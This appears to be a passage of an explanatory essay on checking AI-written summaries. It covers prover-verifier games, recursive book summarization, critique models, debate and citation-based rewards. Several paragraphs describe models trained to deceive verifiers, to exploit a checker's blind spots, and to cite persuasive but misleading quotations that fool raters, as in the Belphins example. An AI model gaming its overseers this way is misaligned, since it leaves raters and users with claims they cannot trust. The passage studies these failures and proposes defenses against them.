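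The main lesson for summaries is that text a small model could check was also easier for people to check. But the method doesn't transfer directly, because a summary has no single correct answer to compare with. A developer would need source texts paired with summaries that contain known errors, perhaps planted ones, and the model might learn to avoid only those kinds of errors.

Retraining the verifier matters too. The best faithfulness checkers score only about 80% against human labels, and a model trained against a fixed checker could learn to make the errors that the checker misses. In Kirchner and colleagues' tests, new provers trained only to deceive could still fool some verifiers a thousandth of their size until the fourth round. After the initial round, the provers failed against verifiers ten times larger than these for as long as the tests ran.

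*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model learns only to solve problems, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning and answer exactly. But the readable version is still a rewording, so someone has to check that it matches the original.

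Other recent work suggests that models need a separate reward for checkability. Khan and Bhuyan found that training models to find correct answers did not clearly improve their citations. *C²-Cite* instead trains models directly on citation. Since software can copy quotations exactly, training can focus on the harder tasks of choosing which passage to cite and judging whether it supports the whole sentence.

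### Help for the rater

Developers can also make the rater's job easier. To judge a summary of a novel, a rater would normally have to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by dividing each book into sections. A model summarized the sections, then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary was left. Raters compared summaries of a single section or group at a time. Collecting an example for a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

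If the final summary contains a surprising fact, a person can trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original text. About 5% of the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but many left out important details or missed the broader context. A version of the model trained only on human examples produced a summary of Barack Obama's memoir that included the lines "He introduces Laura. She has been diagnosed with aggressive breast cancer" but didn't explain who Laura was.

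Each step can also pass on earlier mistakes. If 95% of the facts in each of four layers are faithful to the layer below, only about 81% of the facts in the top summary are faithful to the book. A rater who compares the top summary only with the layer beneath it sees just the errors made in the last step, which affect 5% of the facts.

A model that criticizes summaries can also help people check them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who saw such critiques found more flaws in about the same time, and gave lower ratings. The number of critiques they used was similar to the number of flaws they found without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the raters found more major ones too. The biggest increase was in coverage problems, which quotations seldom reveal. However, the critique model had learned from the same group of raters, so it may miss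 some of the same kinds of flaws they do.

A debate gives the rater two opposing critics. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue for different answers to a question about a story over several rounds, supporting their arguments with verified quotations from it. A judge who can't read the story then decides between them. Kirchner and colleagues say the experiment showed that models trained only to persuade, without known correct answers, could help both human and machine judges.

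The judges could rely on the quotations. Without them, a judge who can't see the story can't tell an accurate statement about it from an invented one. The reward model was in this position when Wen and colleagues trained their model. The opposing debater also makes it harder to quote selectively. If one debater quoted the knee trial's 61%, the other could answer with "The difference was not statistically significant."

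Debate has not always helped. In a 2022 study cited by Kirchner and colleagues, debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Debate also relies on a debater finding the sentence that exposes a misleading quotation, and on the judge understanding why that sentence matters.

### Persuasive quotations

A model rewarded for quotations that convince raters could learn to choose the most persuasive ones instead of the most representative. Wen and colleagues report an example involving a story with robots called Belphins. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that the Belphins were an alien race, and quoted the story in support. An evaluator objected that the untrained model's quotation did not show that the Belphins weren't robots, but the trained model's quotations were convincing.

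GopherCite's reward model was vulnerable to the same problem because its input included only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the page. Picking the best of many answers could make this worse. Suppose 5% of candidate answers make a wrong claim and attach a genuine quotation that seems to prove it. A set of 64 candidates would then have a 96% chance of containing at least one such answer. The reward model won't always rank it highest, since a sound candidate may score just as well, but nothing in the model's input would count against the misleading one.

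Menick and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of quoting a study without mentioning that others failed to replicate it. A summary would do this if it reported Wen and colleagues' error rates but left out the later replication. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim, as in a debate.

The objection is strongest when the reward depends on the quotation alone. It is weaker if the rater also sees the surrounding text, or if an opponent can quote from the same source. Developers could also have a few raters read the full source for a random sample of summaries and heavily penalize misleading quotations. Those raters would need much more than three minutes for each summary.
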